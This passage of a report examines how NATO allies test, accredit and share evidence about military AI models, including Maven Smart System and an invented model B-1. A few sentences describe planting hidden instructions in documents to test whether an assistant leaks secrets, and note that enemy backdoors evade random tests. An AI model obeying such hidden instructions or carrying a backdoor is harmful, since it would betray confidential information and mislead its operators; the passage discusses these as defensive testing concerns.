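B's task would be easier if A had tested well from the start and kept the records. The European Defence Agency's annex of example frameworks describes a ten-level process that draws on a scheme Lavin and Renard proposed for machine learning in 2020. Each level ends in a review where people decide how the work should continue.

| Level | Name | What the reviewers examine |
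|---|---|---|
| 0 | First principles | The mathematics and the possible military use; no data yet |
| 1 | Goal-orientated research | Small experiments on sample data |
| 2 | Proof of principle | Repeatable evidence for the research claims, often from public or simulated data |
| 3 | Systems development | Software design, documentation, and version control for models and datasets |
| 4 | Proof of concept | Benefit in at least one real application, using real and representative data |
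| 5 | AI capability | The choice of test scenarios and the risk from untested ones |
| 6 | Application | Code, data handling and technical requirements, in conditions close to real use |
| 7 | Integration | Data handling and tests inside existing military systems |
| 8 | System ready | All specifications; whether and when to deploy |
| 9 | Monitoring | Performance in service and proposed changes |

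The step from level 3 to level 4 matters particularly to an ally. Until then, developers may work largely with simulated data, which is cheap and easy to share. At level 4 the agency wants real data from different uses, even if the simulated data has matched real data in statistical checks. A model that has never gone beyond level 3 might therefore come with an impressive report based largely on simulated data.

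Levels 5 to 8 also include steps that outsiders can check. At level 6, developers should collect negative examples, pictures chosen because the model is likely to get them wrong. At level 8, they should stress-test the whole system, not just the model. If anybody changes a component of a system in service, it goes back to level 7 or earlier.

These are suggestions to developers and don't set pass marks or numbers of trials. The process also assumes that the same organisation, or at least its customer, follows the model from the first idea. B joins at about level 7, after the earlier reviews have finished in another country. It could reasonably ask A for the record of each review and then do levels 7 and 8 itself, with its own pictures and analysts. If A has no records for levels 4 and 5, B would be wise to repeat those too.

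### NATO's testing network

Small countries would gain most from sharing laboratories and methods. In its revised AI strategy of 2024, NATO promised "key elements" of an alliance-wide testing landscape for AI, rather than a complete system. These elements were to use test centres affiliated with NATO's Defence Innovation Accelerator for the North Atlantic (DIANA). Under the strategy, the centres should be able to assess more than accuracy, including whether an AI application can be used safely and in line with NATO's six principles. To help them, NATO planned to recommend a baseline of best practice in testing and certification.

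DIANA mainly helps companies develop products. It connects them with business accelerators, test centres, mentors and military users, and its 2026 programme took in 150 innovators, GovConExec reports. A start-up with a new sensor can therefore get help with testing. But this help doesn't give an ally a place to send a model that another government built, particularly if the model or the test images are secret.

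NATO's more visible testing effort comes from its *Rapid Adoption Action Plan* (2025), which heads of state and government endorsed that June. The plan aims to get new technological products into service generally within 24 months of someone identifying a need, with no more than about 12 of those months spent on testing and integration. Allies also agreed to accept more "acquisition and procedural risks". The plan covers new technology in general and doesn't name AI.

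To provide places for the tests, NATO set up pilot innovation ranges, permanent sites where companies and armed forces can try products in realistic conditions. ASDNews lists five and their subjects:

- Latvia tests drones and counter-drone systems.
- Estonia tests cyber and information technology.
- Finland and Sweden together test communications, which is why some press reports count six ranges.
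- Italy tests underwater systems.
- The Netherlands tests autonomous vessels and seabed security in shallow water.

None of them focuses mainly on AI, although many of the products contain it. The clearest examples come from Finland. *Innovation ranges*, published by the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, reports that an event there in December 2025 included AI-enabled decision support. It also reports that companies tested AI products again in June 2026, along with communications, sensors and autonomous systems, but it gives no results for the AI.

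Latvia's range has been the busiest. NATO held the first campaign there in March 2026 and has scheduled the fifth for 7 December. In October the alliance ran two weeks of experiments at Latvian bases on networks, targeting and counter-drone systems. According to *Destroying 9 million drones a year* (Cazalet, 2026), these included using AI to make different command systems work together. Admiral Vandier said the purpose was to find out which problems NATO and the companies had to solve. An experiment can do that without measuring how often the AI is wrong.

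Other allied tests mainly check whether products can connect. Products that exchange messages correctly can still mistake a bird for a drone. NATO's communications agency, the NCIA, ran one such exercise in the Netherlands in May 2026, with about 300 people, more than 60 commercial counter-drone systems and 40 pieces of command software.

AlliedTechLabs, a centre that will develop and test AI as well as 5G and 6G networks, opened in Latvia on 30 October 2026 and is too new to have a track record. Militarnyi's *Latvia Opens Military AI and 6G Communications Testing Center With U.S. Participation* (2026) describes it as a unit of a Latvian research institute, with support from the country's defence ministry and involvement from a US defence office for wireless technology.

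### The innovation badge

NATO also plans to award an innovation badge to products that have gone through its tests. A NATO official described it to the UK Defence Journal as assurance from a trusted party and "not a certification". For counter-drone systems, the badge would give a score from one to ten for each use, such as protecting a convoy or a stretch of border. This is a better design than a single pass mark because a buyer could see that one product suits convoys and another suits borders, without NATO having to rank them overall.

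NATO also wants scores from different test ranges to be comparable. Observers from other ranges are to attend each range's tests. The UK Defence Journal reported that the alliance has worked with Britain, the Netherlands and Latvia to adapt a European civilian standard for testing counter-drone systems, keeping it flexible enough to change with the technology.

A badge covers the whole product. If a system stops eight drones out of ten, a buyer can't tell from the score whether the AI failed to recognise the other two or the interceptor missed them. The number of trials also matters, and it is limited because each flight costs money and a campaign lasts only days. Even a system that stopped all ten drones in a test would have a 95% upper confidence bound of about 26% on its failure rate. Ruitenberg (2026) noted in *At a NATO range in Latvia, hits and misses mark Europe's counter-drone journey*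 that interceptors have to work every time to prevent losses. Buyers should want to see the number of flights next to the score.

Each badge applies to the configuration that NATO tested. A significant change would require a new test, while a minor update might not, and in May 2026 NATO was still negotiating with its members how to distinguish the two. This is hard with AI because a company can retrain its model on pictures of a new drone overnight, changing millions of weights. The product might then behave quite differently, even though its hardware is the same. It would be safer to treat retraining as a significant change until the maker has at least repeated the main tests.

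Retesting may be too slow to keep up with changing tactics in any case. According to Defense News (2026), Claudio Palestini, who heads NATO's work on adopting new technology, said that drone tactics in Ukraine had changed every two to three weeks on average between 2023 and 2025. NATO aimed for a test campaign about every six weeks, so tactics could change two or three times between campaigns.

NATO expected to agree the rules with its members over the summer and award the first pilot badges in September 2026. By early December there was no public report that it had awarded any. *Procurement in one day* (Cazalet, 2026) reports that the related marketplace for counter-drone systems opened on 5 November with 16 products from five companies, grouped under four uses. In July NATO had promised that the systems on sale would be "NATO-tested", but a tested product doesn't necessarily hold a badge.

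The action plan does not oblige one ally to accept another's test results. Allies are to speed up "cross-recognition of certification standards" only on a voluntary basis, and each is responsible for carrying out the plan. That provision covers only standards, so two countries could agree that a standard is sound and each still insist on running its own tests.

Members that buy through NATO's counter-drone marketplace can still run their own tests. They can buy from its catalogue without holding another tender, according to The Brussels Times' *NATO launches counter-drone tech marketplace to fast-track new defence capacities* (2026). NATO has set up common funding for countries that want to try a counter-drone system before they buy it, for instance by leasing one for a month or two.

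## Getting a shared system approved

A system needs approval before it can be used, even if it has tested well. NATO's rules require security accreditation for any system that will handle NATO classified information. NATO has also been developing a certification of responsible use to check that AI projects follow the alliance's principles, but this is much less advanced. The approvals that NATO and its suppliers announced in 2026 mostly concerned security, so they are good evidence that a system protects secrets but weak evidence that its models give correct results.

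### The rules and the authorities

MRU's *Cybersecurity Standards According to NATO Requirements*, a report from a Lithuanian university, treats NATO's main security policies as classified or restricted. Outsiders can still follow the procedure, because NATO has released two of the directives that put its security policy into practice. The *Primary Directive on CIS Security* (2013) sets out the aims, and the *Management Directive on CIS Security* (2015) the steps. CIS stands for communication and information system, NATO's term for computers and the networks that join them.

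The directives have no special procedure for AI, and NATO may have revised them since. Parts of the process were evidently still in use in February 2026. *2026-0019 Security Accreditation Activities (NS)* (aijobs.app, 2026), a recruiter's copy of a contract notice, advertises for someone to review security test plans and reports of the kind the 2015 directive describes.

Accreditation serves five objectives. The system should keep information from people who have no right to see it (confidentiality), prevent unauthorised changes (integrity), work when people need it (availability), establish who its users are (authentication), and keep enough evidence that users can't later deny what they did (non-repudiation).

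The directives bind NATO's own systems and any national system that handles NATO classified information. They divide the work among four authorities:

- The planning authority designs the security of the system and draws up the plan for accreditation.
- The provider runs the system and supplies the evidence.
- The operational authority decides what the system is for and represents the people who will use it.
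- The security accreditation authority sets the conditions and makes the decision.

One organisation can hold several of these roles, but it has to keep accreditation separate from the rest. NATO has accreditation authorities for its own systems, and a NATO board keeps their decisions consistent. Member countries have their own authorities for national systems. When a system falls under several authorities, they have to coordinate, for instance by forming a joint board.

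### From the first plan to a decision

Suppose that A, B and C in the invented coalition all belong to NATO, and that their joint headquarters wants to run model B-1 on a network holding NATO Secret reports. The application would go roughly as follows:

1. The planners notify the accreditation authority and write an accreditation plan, which describes the system, the work ahead and the documents they will produce. The authority approves the plan.
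2. All four authorities assess the risks together. They list what an attacker might want, how the attacker might get it and how much harm would follow, then choose protective measures.
3. The planners write a statement of security requirements, which defines what it means for this system to be secure. It becomes a binding agreement between the provider and the accreditation authority.
4. The provider writes operating procedures for users and administrators, and a plan for testing the security measures. The accreditation authority approves both.
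5. If the system needs a trial before it goes into its final setting, the authority can grant an approval for testing. This fixes the scope, the classification of the data, the test plan and the time allowed.
6. The provider runs the security tests and reports the results, and the authority decides.
7. After accreditation, the operational authority evaluates the system for its intended work and authorises its use.

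The test plan must give each test an objective, a method and a pass criterion. For example, a tester might use an account belonging to C to try to open a picture that A has reserved for its own staff. The system would pass if it refused and recorded the attempt. The directive requires tests only of security functions, although a test of whether the system can find tanks in snow could be just as precise.

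Some components need separate approval before they can go into the system. According to NATO's register of security products, a national authority must evaluate and approve operating systems, encryption equipment, products that guard the boundary between networks, and products that prevent equipment from leaking secrets through stray radio signals. That approval means a product is suitable for protecting NATO information, and the accreditation authority then decides whether it suits the particular system. A model that recognises vehicles is not a security product, so it does not need this evaluation.

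Some risk remains however thorough the work is. The operational authority has to accept that risk formally, and except in special circumstances it can't accept more than the accreditation authority considers tolerable. A commander who wants B-1 by Friday therefore can't normally skip the tests by taking responsibility for the risk.

The accreditation authority can respond to a new application in three ways. If the system meets every requirement, the authority can accredit it for up to 36 months, under stated conditions. If some requirements are still unmet, it can grant an interim accreditation that sets a deadline, lists the remaining work and imposes temporary limits, such as switching off certain functions. It can also refuse, but must name the deficiencies and the corrections needed. It must do the same if it later revokes an accreditation.

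Inspections continue after the decision. They range from reading the documents to a simulated attack by an independent team, which may happen without the full knowledge of the people who run the system. The 2015 directive was written with ordinary break-in tools in mind for these attacks. An authority that understood language models could reasonably ask the team to also hide instructions in documents, because an assistant that can be tricked into revealing a secret fails on confidentiality.

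Connecting two systems requires further accreditation. If the joint headquarters links its network to C's national network, the authorities have to approve the connection, the services that pass over it and the tests of its safeguards. Each system must treat the other as untrusted. This rule is sound for stopping malicious software and leaks, but it would not stop a false report in the right format with a valid label.

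### Clouds, platforms, applications and models

An AI system has several layers, and people can easily mistake approval of one layer for approval of everything above it. A cloud supplies the computers, and a platform runs on them and links the data. Staff use applications on the platform, such as a map or a targeting list, and models do particular jobs inside those applications.

| Layer | Example | What security authorities examine | What their approval leaves open |
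|---|---|---|---|
| Cloud | Amazon's AWS | Data centres and the services offered for rent | Whatever the customer builds there |
| Platform | N-MSS | Access, logs, connections and administration | Whether each application does its job well |
| Application | A targeting tool in N-MSS | Security tests, settings and control of updates | Whether its answers are right |
| Model | Mistral, Llama or the invented B-1 | Its effect on the security of the system around it | How often it is wrong, and in what conditions |

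Amazon's approval in September 2026 belongs to the first layer. It covers only NATO Restricted information, which the 2013 directive lets people read without a security clearance. Kelly (2026), in *AWS becomes first hyperscaler to secure 'NATO Restricted' approval*, nonetheless wrote that members could now host "highly sensitive data" in the company's cloud.

Amazon first documented how its services met D32, NATO's technical directive on handling Restricted information in a public cloud. Spain's national cryptology centre then assessed the services against the directive, and NATO approved the findings and made them available to every member, Stanciuc reports. Customers can build systems for Restricted information in any of Amazon's 15 regions (groups of data centres) in NATO countries, seven of them in mainland Europe.

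Spain also cleared the Spanish region for its own equivalent of NATO Restricted, which required a security evaluation of the data centres there. The Spanish catalogue of approved products lists 28 of Amazon's security services and features. A ministry that wanted to use another Amazon service, such as one that runs AI models, would have to check whether the approvals cover it.

NATO members still have to approve the systems they build on Amazon's cloud. A Spanish defence body can now run Restricted work in the Spanish region, but only after the Spanish authorities accredit its system. Other governments keep their national procedures too. NATO leaves accreditation at the Restricted level to the members and to its communications agency, the NCIA. Since the NCIA also builds and runs systems for the alliance, it has to keep the staff who accredit a system separate from those who provide it.

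Amazon expects the common approval to save its customers time and money, which is plausible because 32 governments no longer each need to begin by examining the same data centres. The saving is smaller for AI used in operations. If B follows the British rule and trained B-1 on secret pictures, the model is also secret, and B can't put it in a cloud cleared only for Restricted information.

The NCIA developed the NATO Software Factory, a cloud environment in which teams write, test and deliver applications. More than 200 teams and 3,500 people use it. NCIA's *NATO Software Factory revalidated as trusted platform for secure digital delivery* (2026) reports that NATO's accreditation board renewed the factory's approval in February 2026. The announcement refers to NATO's "highest security standards" but doesn't give a classification level, so it doesn't show whether the factory may hold more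 sensitive data than Amazon's cloud.

The agency dates the first accreditation to 2022. Even if that was in December, more than 36 months passed before the renewal, which is longer than the 2015 directive allows. NATO may have extended the approval in between, first granted an interim one, or changed the limit. The accreditation covers the workshop, not each product.

### The approval of N-MSS

NATO bought N-MSS from Palantir in March 2025. Rozouvan (2025) reported in *NATO agrees sole-source procurement of Palantir's Maven* that the allies had agreed to buy it without competing offers and that the purchase took six months, one of the quickest in NATO's history. NATO's military headquarters, SHAPE, defended the choice by pointing out that Maven was already "active and proven" in nine member countries. SHAPE expected to have the system in use in May 2025.

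N-MSS works alongside NATO's existing command systems rather than replacing them. It draws data from those systems, from other companies' applications and from custom software, and arranges the data in a common structure so that staff can combine it. For example, an officer can combine information from the targeting system, the intelligence system and the operations centre. The platform follows the NATO standards for confidentiality labels and runs on NATO's own servers. Rozouvan (2026) reports in *Maven Smart System achieves full operating capability with NATO* that more than 50 applications went into service on the platform during 2025.

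Maven's AI models are separate from the platform. NATO Joint Warfare Centre's *NATO Maven Smart System Achieves Full Technical Operational Capability* (2026) states that the platform "supports any AI model", gives the French company Mistral and the American company Meta as examples, and says NATO plans to include more. NATO can therefore replace a poor model without replacing the platform, but experience with Maven in nine countries may have involved different models from the ones NATO now uses.

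NATO showed Maven at an interoperability exercise in the second quarter of 2025, but had decided beforehand, for technical reasons, not to test it officially alongside the other products. NATO tested it in several later exercises, including Steadfast Deterrence 2026, which ended on 13 May. Major General Ruprecht von Butler, who commands the Joint Warfare Centre, said that the capabilities tested there "automated scripting and opposition forces responses". The software helped to write the exercise's storyline and the imaginary enemy's moves. That is useful to the staff who run exercises, but it is a different task from finding real vehicles or summarising real intelligence.

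On 22 June 2026, N-MSS reached what NATO calls full technical operational capability. Four days later, the NCIA confirmed to SHAPE in writing that the system had reached this stage and met all the requirements of NATO's operational command. Separately, the accreditation board gave N-MSS full security accreditation for NATO's classified network. Colonel Arnel David, the American officer who directs NATO's Maven team, said this allowed its use "for everything, including exercises, missions and activities". By the time SIGNAL Media later interviewed him, the system had more than 10,000 users and the team had eight members, a number it planned to double.

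If the 36-month limit still applies, NATO will have to renew the accreditation by June 2029. The permission that covered the preceding year is less clear. A system that handles classified information needs some form of approval, so if SHAPE did start using N-MSS in May 2025, the board had presumably granted an interim accreditation or an approval for testing. Either would have come with conditions, perhaps including limits on the AI, but NATO's announcements don't mention them.

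The announcements also contain little about how the models were tested. The Joint Warfare Centre reports that the *platform* was tested extensively for a year, but it does not give any model's error rate, the number of trials, the test conditions or the names of the testers, and it does not mention red-teaming. NATO may well have such results and keep them secret, since an enemy could exploit a list of the conditions in which a model fails. But the members' parliaments and the public have been told only that the system met its requirements, not whether any requirement concerned accuracy.

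### Whether a new model needs a new decision

NATO plans to add models to N-MSS, so it matters whether the June 2026 accreditation covers them in advance. Under the 2015 directive, the provider must review every change to a system for its effect on security. The accreditation authority must be told of any proposed change to the configuration, and it then advises on the security implications. Adding a model is surely such a change.

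That is less than a new accreditation. The accreditation statement or the security requirements should list the changes that require a new accreditation or the authority's consent beforehand. NATO has not published those documents for N-MSS. The board may have required a new approval for every new model, or it may have approved a standard way of running models, with fixed limits on what they can read and send, and let the Maven team swap models within those limits.

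The second arrangement would make sense for security. If a model can read only the files its user may read, and can't send anything out of the network, replacing it creates few new ways to leak secrets. But the arrangement would be poor for accuracy, because a retrained version of B-1 could run within the same limits, leak nothing and still find far fewer vehicles.

The pace of development also makes approval harder. Lieutenant Colonel Lubecke told SIGNAL Media that the Maven team reaches milestones within days or weeks where older programmes took years. An accreditation board could not repeat its full procedure that often. It might be workable for the board to review only changes that give a model new data, new tools or a new use, and to allow smaller changes after automatic tests. To check accuracy, the operational authority would need the stricter rule suggested for the innovation badge,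 which requires repeating the main tests after any retraining.

### Certifying responsible use

NATO has another procedure that could detect a bad model. It starts from the six principles of the 2021 AI strategy, which apply to every type of AI application from development to use. NATO's published summary words them broadly, but each suggests questions to ask about a particular system. The last column below applies them to the invented coalition.

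| Principle | What NATO and its members committed to | A question about model B-1 |
|---|---|---|
| Lawfulness | Following national and international law, including the law of war | Have lawyers reviewed its use in targeting? |
| Responsibility and accountability | Appropriate care, with clear human responsibility | Which officer answers for a false report? |
| Explainability and traceability | AI that people can adequately understand and review | Which version marked this tank, and in which picture? |
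| Reliability | Well-defined uses, and testing within them throughout the system's life | How many tanks does it miss in snow? |
| Governability | Detecting unintended effects and being able to switch the system off | Can the headquarters stop it without B's help? |
| Bias mitigation | Steps to reduce unintended bias in AI and data | Does it mistake one community's lorries for military vehicles more often? |

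The reliability row covers a question that security accreditation leaves out. NATO also promised to assess the risks or impact of AI before deploying it, and called for security certification designed for AI, including audits that stress-test systems. If carried out fully, these commitments would fill most of the gap.

NATO gave its Data and Artificial Intelligence Review Board the task of putting them into practice. Each member country nominates one person, who may come from government, a university, a company or civil society. According to NATO's description of its functions, the board produces guidance and checklists and gives countries a place to compare their practices. It must also avoid unnecessarily slowing the adoption of AI. The description does not give it the power to approve or stop a particular system.

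Project owners in NATO bodies are to assess periodically how well their own work follows the principles. This has some merit, since the people who built a system know where it is weak and can admit it early. But they also want their project to succeed, which creates a conflict of interest. Security accreditation, unlike self-assessment, deals with that conflict by separating the authority that decides from everyone who builds, runs or uses the system.

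The board's main product was to be a certification standard. NATO (2023) announced that work had begun on 7 February 2023 and was due to finish by the end of that year. The standard would turn the principles into concrete checks, particularly on governability, traceability and reliability, for both companies and public institutions. As of early December 2026, there is no clear public record that NATO has issued it. NATO might have issued it internally or put the material into other guidance, but a company can't show that it meets the standard without access to it.

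NATO intended it as a process standard, so a certificate might show that B had tested B-1 in its stated use and kept the results, but not that the results were good. The certificate would still be useful, because C would know that the results exist and could ask for them.

Even a published standard would bind only NATO's own bodies, and members could choose whether to use it. In the coalition, B could therefore sell or give B-1 to C without a certificate unless C asked for one.

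### The case that nobody has to check the model

Critics of the present arrangements can argue that accreditation establishes whether a system protects information without testing how accurate it is. Suppose B-1 arrives intact, runs on a secure network and shows its results only to the right people, but mistakes one in ten civilian buses for tanks. It meets the integrity objective because its weights are exactly the ones B sent, and the logs will show who received each false report. Accreditors could do their job properly and still approve it.

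The argument is too strong if it means that accreditors have no interest in how a model behaves. A backdoor planted by an enemy, or an assistant that obeys hidden instructions, threatens the security of the system, so an authority would be right to demand tests for both. The argument holds much better for ordinary mistakes. Civilian law is unlikely to help, because the EU's AI Act applies to civilian deployment, as MRU explains. A company that sells a product for both civilian and military use has to satisfy both EU law and NATO's accreditors, but a purely military model is not subject to the civilian checks.

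Defenders of the approval process can reply that accreditation was meant to be only one of several checks. The 2015 directive gives the operational authority a separate duty to evaluate a system and authorise its use, and that authority has good reason to reject a tool that misleads its own staff. N-MSS went through a year of exercises, and the NCIA confirmed that it met the operational command's requirements. National ministries can also review AI before their forces use it, as Britain's rules require.

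Exercises could provide some of the missing evidence. The organisers know where every simulated tank is, so they could count how many a model found, which is much harder in a real war. But they have to plan the count in advance and give the model realistic material. If a language model writes the enemy's messages and a related model summarises them, the summaries may look better than they would with real intercepted messages, which are full of slang, noise and mistakes. Without a count, officers' satisfaction with the software is better evidence that it is convenient than that it is accurate.

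National review is also less dependable for a common platform than for a model that one ally hands to another. A British officer can ask for test results before British forces adopt a foreign model. It is harder to say who should ask when a Belgian and a Canadian use N-MSS together in a NATO headquarters. The principles leave open whether NATO or the nations do the checking, so each side can assume in good faith that the other has tested a model.

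The critics have the stronger case on the public evidence, although secret test results could change that. The operational evaluation is the right place to check the models, but the 2015 directive doesn't specify what it should contain. NATO could require the operational authority to name each model and its use, count the errors in that use and sign for the result, as it already does for the remaining security risk. An approval for testing would let the authority collect much of the evidence on real classified data while the accreditors did their work, so the extra check need not add many months.

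## Deciding how far to accept another country's evidence

When B gives C model B-1 and a test report, C has to decide how much of B's work to repeat. C has to decide this even if NATO has approved the network or platform, because each government remains responsible for what its own forces do with a model. Under mutual recognition, which American officials call reciprocity, countries agree to accept each other's test results or approvals without repeating the work. The allies already do this to a limited extent, for instance when they rely on Spain's assessment of Amazon's cloud.

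C can also accept only part of a report. It might believe all the numbers and still reject the model because the model mistakes one bus in a hundred for a tank, an error rate that B accepts but C does not.

### Four ways to use an ally's tests

Country C can accept country B's result, check a sample of it, repeat the tests, or join B in testing from the start. The figures below are invented for a case in which C has two testers.

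| Choice | C's work | Time until C has an answer | What C can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accept the result | 3 tester-days, to read the report | A few days | Whatever B missed or left out; differences between B's use and C's |
| Check a sample | 20 tester-days | Two weeks | Rare faults and small drops in performance |
| Repeat the tests | 150 tester-days | Fifteen weeks | Faults that B's test design could not reveal, if C copies the design |
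| Test jointly | 45 tester-days | As long as B takes to build and test the model | Mistakes in assumptions that both countries share |

Accepting B's result makes sense when a mistake would do little harm and be easy to notice and reverse. C should still find out who did the tests. Otherwise it might accept B-1 because A has already done so, without knowing that A relied on B's result and that both approvals rest on the same tests.

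C can use a sample to check B's honesty or the model's fitness for C's own use, but each check needs different pictures. To check B's records, C can pick 60 of B's test pictures at random, run the model on them again and compare the answers with those in the report. If 5% of the recorded answers are wrong, C has a 95% chance of finding at least one. If only 1% are wrong, the chance falls to 45%. Even if every answer matches, C will not learn how the model performs in snow, because the sample contains only B's pictures.

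C needs its own pictures to check fitness. Suppose B reports that the model finds 90% of tanks in snow. C collects 50 independent pictures of tanks in snow and decides beforehand to challenge the report if the model misses ten or more.

| Tanks the model really finds in snow | Chance that C challenges the report |
|---|---|
| 90%, as B reported | 2% |
| 80% | 56% |
| 70% | 96% |

The check would almost certainly find a serious weakness, but it would miss a moderate one nearly half the time. It would also be very unlikely to find a backdoor, for the same reason B's random tests would be.

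Repeating the tests gives C the most independence, and may be worth the money if C suspects that B has something to hide. But if C buys the same pictures and uses the same labels, it will repeat B's mistakes. C would learn more by using different pictures to answer the same questions.

Joint testing lets country C ask for snow pictures while country B can still add them to the training data. But C's testers may come to share the developers' assumptions, and if both teams agree to leave out night pictures, others may not notice. Each country can reduce this risk by keeping some test pictures secret from the other until the model is finished.

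### What C can do with two testers

In the invented coalition, C has twelve weeks before the operation, which gives its two testers 120 tester-days. Repeating B's tests of B-1 would take 150 tester-days, so C can't repeat them all even if its testers do nothing else. C also has to judge a tool that translates foreign newspapers, a program that forecasts demand for spare parts, and the headquarters' document assistant.

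C could accept its allies' results for the translation tool and the spare-parts program, which would take six tester-days. A bad newspaper translation would be embarrassing, but a linguist can correct it, and storekeepers will notice if the wrong parts arrive. The document assistant can reveal secrets, so C could spend 20 tester-days testing it on a sample that includes documents with hidden instructions. C could spend another 20 checking B-1 on snow pictures and 45 joining B's tests of the next version. The total is 91 tester-days, which leaves 29 for unexpected problems.

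Asking A to test B-1 on C's behalf would be cheaper, and A has the staff. But B-1 is descended from A's model, so A's testers may overlook weaknesses that their colleagues are used to. C would do better to have A run the tests on pictures that C has chosen and labelled.

A country can also rent an ally's test site. *Military AI Cooperation Toolbox* (Stanley-Lockman, 2021) describes international test and evaluation agreements between the United States and some of its allies. These let a country pay for each test at another's facilities instead of building its own. The agreements can cover several test periods over several years, which suits AI because models keep changing. They also let the Pentagon post staff to a foreign facility, and they provide a legal way to exchange test data.

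Reluctance to share evidence is a bigger obstacle. Stanley-Lockman points out that governments may hesitate to share test data that reveals weaknesses in their systems. A government may also not have the right to share it, because most American defence contracts leave the data rights with the contractor. C should therefore ask who owns the results before it plans on receiving them.

### Why 32 members would need 496 agreements

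NATO has 32 members. If every pair negotiated its own agreement on mutual recognition, the number of agreements would be:

32 × 31 / 2 = 496

If 32 countries each signed a separate agreement with every other, they would need 496 agreements. Each agreement works in two directions, so together they would contain 992 promises to accept another country's evidence. A country that changed its testing rules might have to reopen 31 agreements. A single common agreement would need only 32 signatures.

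In 2021, the allies were a long way from agreeing to accept each other's test results. Stanley-Lockman lists 11 countries that had bilateral test agreements with the United States. Ten of them are now NATO members, and the other 21 members, excluding the United States, had no such agreement. The Five Eyes countries had a joint testing programme, and the United States had begun talks in the 2018 budget year on a similar one with Britain, France, Germany and Italy. These agreements help countries share facilities and data, which is different from promising to accept the results.

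The need to satisfy the most cautious member limits what a common agreement can cover. The Common Criteria Recognition Arrangement is a precedent from civilian computer security. Under it, about thirty countries accept each other's security certificates for products such as firewalls, but generally only up to a modest depth of evaluation. A government can also make exceptions for national security. Allies could probably agree on something similar for translation tools long before they agreed on targeting. NATO's Rapid Adoption Action Plan leaves even the recognition of standards voluntary.

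A common form for test reports would be an easier first step. Every country would state the use, the version, and the number of trials and mistakes in each condition. No country would have to accept another's conclusions, but C could read reports from 31 countries in a single format.

### The national rules behind a test report

C can judge a report more easily if it knows what the sending country requires of its testers. JSP 936, the British defence ministry's rulebook on dependable AI, is probably the most useful to an ally because it covers sharing directly. C can ask for the written information that must come with a British model and for the responsible officer's decision, although the rulebook doesn't oblige C to accept either.

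Canada's defence ministry published an AI strategy in 2024 that covers partnerships as well as ethics, safety and trust. The strategy sets aims, so a Canadian test report that cites it would still need to explain the test method. Australian defence scientists published a practical method for ethical AI in 2021, with a checklist, a risk matrix and a fuller plan for riskier projects. They offered it as research, not binding policy, so C would have to ask whether a particular Australian project had followed it.

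The United States has more testers than any other ally and a long tradition of independent testing. The Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons, as issued in January 2023, requires realistic tests and, for some weapons, senior reviews both before development and before fielding. It covers weapons that can select and engage targets by themselves, so it would not normally apply to a model that marks vehicles for an analyst to check.

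The Director, Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E) heads the Pentagon's independent office that checks whether new weapons work before troops receive them. In May 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the office to cut its authorised civilian posts from 126 to 30, according to Defense News' *Pentagon’s push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (2026). His order also ended contractor support within seven days. According to Air Force Times' *Hegseth cuts Pentagon’s testing office in half, appoints new leader*, Hegseth argued that the office had redundant functions, not required by law, that slowed the delivery of good weapons.

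The office has since recovered to 45 civilian posts. *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026), a report by the Government Accountability Office, which audits the government for Congress, gives a breakdown. By January 2026 the cyber programme had nine posts, compared with ten before the cuts, while land warfare had five, down from 19. An ally might therefore have more reason to worry about how thoroughly the office can examine a system for finding tanks than about its cyber work.

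The number of programmes the office oversaw fell from 265 in the 2024 budget year to 173 in 2025. Some programmes had finished testing, merged or ended, so not all of the fall reflects weaker scrutiny. More worryingly, Defense News reported that in February 2026 the office was overseeing 15 of the about 110 active efforts in the Pentagon's fast route for buying new equipment. Staff told GAO that they had more programmes to cover and often lacked the right expertise, particularly in electronic warfare. GAO concluded that troops were more likely to receive weapons with undocumented shortfalls, but it didn't identify a case where this had happened.

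*Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions* (Oliverio, 2026) reports another GAO finding, that the office overseeing the American military's responsible use of AI had filled three of its ten posts by February 2026.

In a separate review, GAO recommended that the Pentagon involve testers in plans to buy weapons, test in repeated rounds and get continuing feedback from users. The Pentagon agreed with seven of the review's 13 recommendations, partly agreed with five and rejected one. If it carries these out, American reports could become more useful to allies, because testers would have a say earlier, before the main decisions.

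An American test report can still be useful, because testers in the army, navy or air force may have done excellent work without DOT&E. But an ally can no longer assume that an independent office looked at it. C should ask who ran the tests, whether DOT&E oversaw them, and whether they took place before or after May 2025.

### Why each country needs its own legal review

Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 addition to the Geneva Conventions, requires a country to find out whether international law would forbid the use of a new weapon, means or method of warfare in some or all circumstances. The duty applies to countries that acquire or adopt a weapon as well as those that develop it. So if B-1 forms part of a weapon system, C must review it even if A and B have already done so.

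A foreign legal review can't replace a country's own because the two countries may have different obligations. Britain, Canada and Australia have joined the treaty that bans cluster munitions, but the United States has not. American lawyers could therefore approve software for planning cluster-munition strikes, but the other three countries' forces could not lawfully use it for that purpose. The United States hasn't joined Additional Protocol I either, but it reviews new weapons under its own policy.

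A legal review also depends on how the model will be used. A's lawyers may have approved A-1 assuming that an analyst would check every mark. If C connects B-1 directly to its artillery, A's review covers neither that model nor that use. Retraining can also reopen the legal question, because a lawyer who relied on a low error rate needs to know whether it has changed. C may reasonably decide that a tool that only sorts old photographs needs no weapons review.

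C can reuse the evidence behind B's review much more easily than its conclusion. C's lawyers can use B's figures on how often the model mistakes buses for tanks, provided that the test pictures resemble the places where C will fight, and then decide for themselves what the law requires. Governments seldom publish these reviews, so C may have to settle for the figures and a description of the approved use.

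### AUKUS trials and export controls

AUKUS has gone further than most groups in testing together. In a trial in Britain in April 2023, the three partners exchanged AI models and retrained them while the drones carrying them were in flight. In a later trial in Australia, they attacked robotic vehicles with lasers, electronic warfare and interference with satellite navigation.

These trials come close to joint testing from the start. A partner that watches its own model fail on an ally's drone learns something that a written report might have left out. But retraining in flight creates a problem for any agreement on mutual recognition, because the model changes between take-off and landing. The partners would have to save each version and agree which tests to repeat before using it again. They have announced what they did in the trials but have published few measurements that another country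 could use.

Export controls used to slow such exchanges. American rules treat military software and technical data much as they treat hardware, so a company could need a licence to send either to an ally. Since 1 September 2024, the United States has exempted many transfers among approved organisations in the three AUKUS countries. Britain and Australia have made matching changes. The American exemption excludes listed technologies, and classified material still needs the usual protection.

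The exemptions could let a British tester receive an American contractor's model in days instead of months. They don't give the tester a right to the model, the training data or the results. A company can still refuse to share them, and a government can still keep them secret. Canada has a separate, older American exemption, so a Canadian tester has to check different rules.

### Other partnerships

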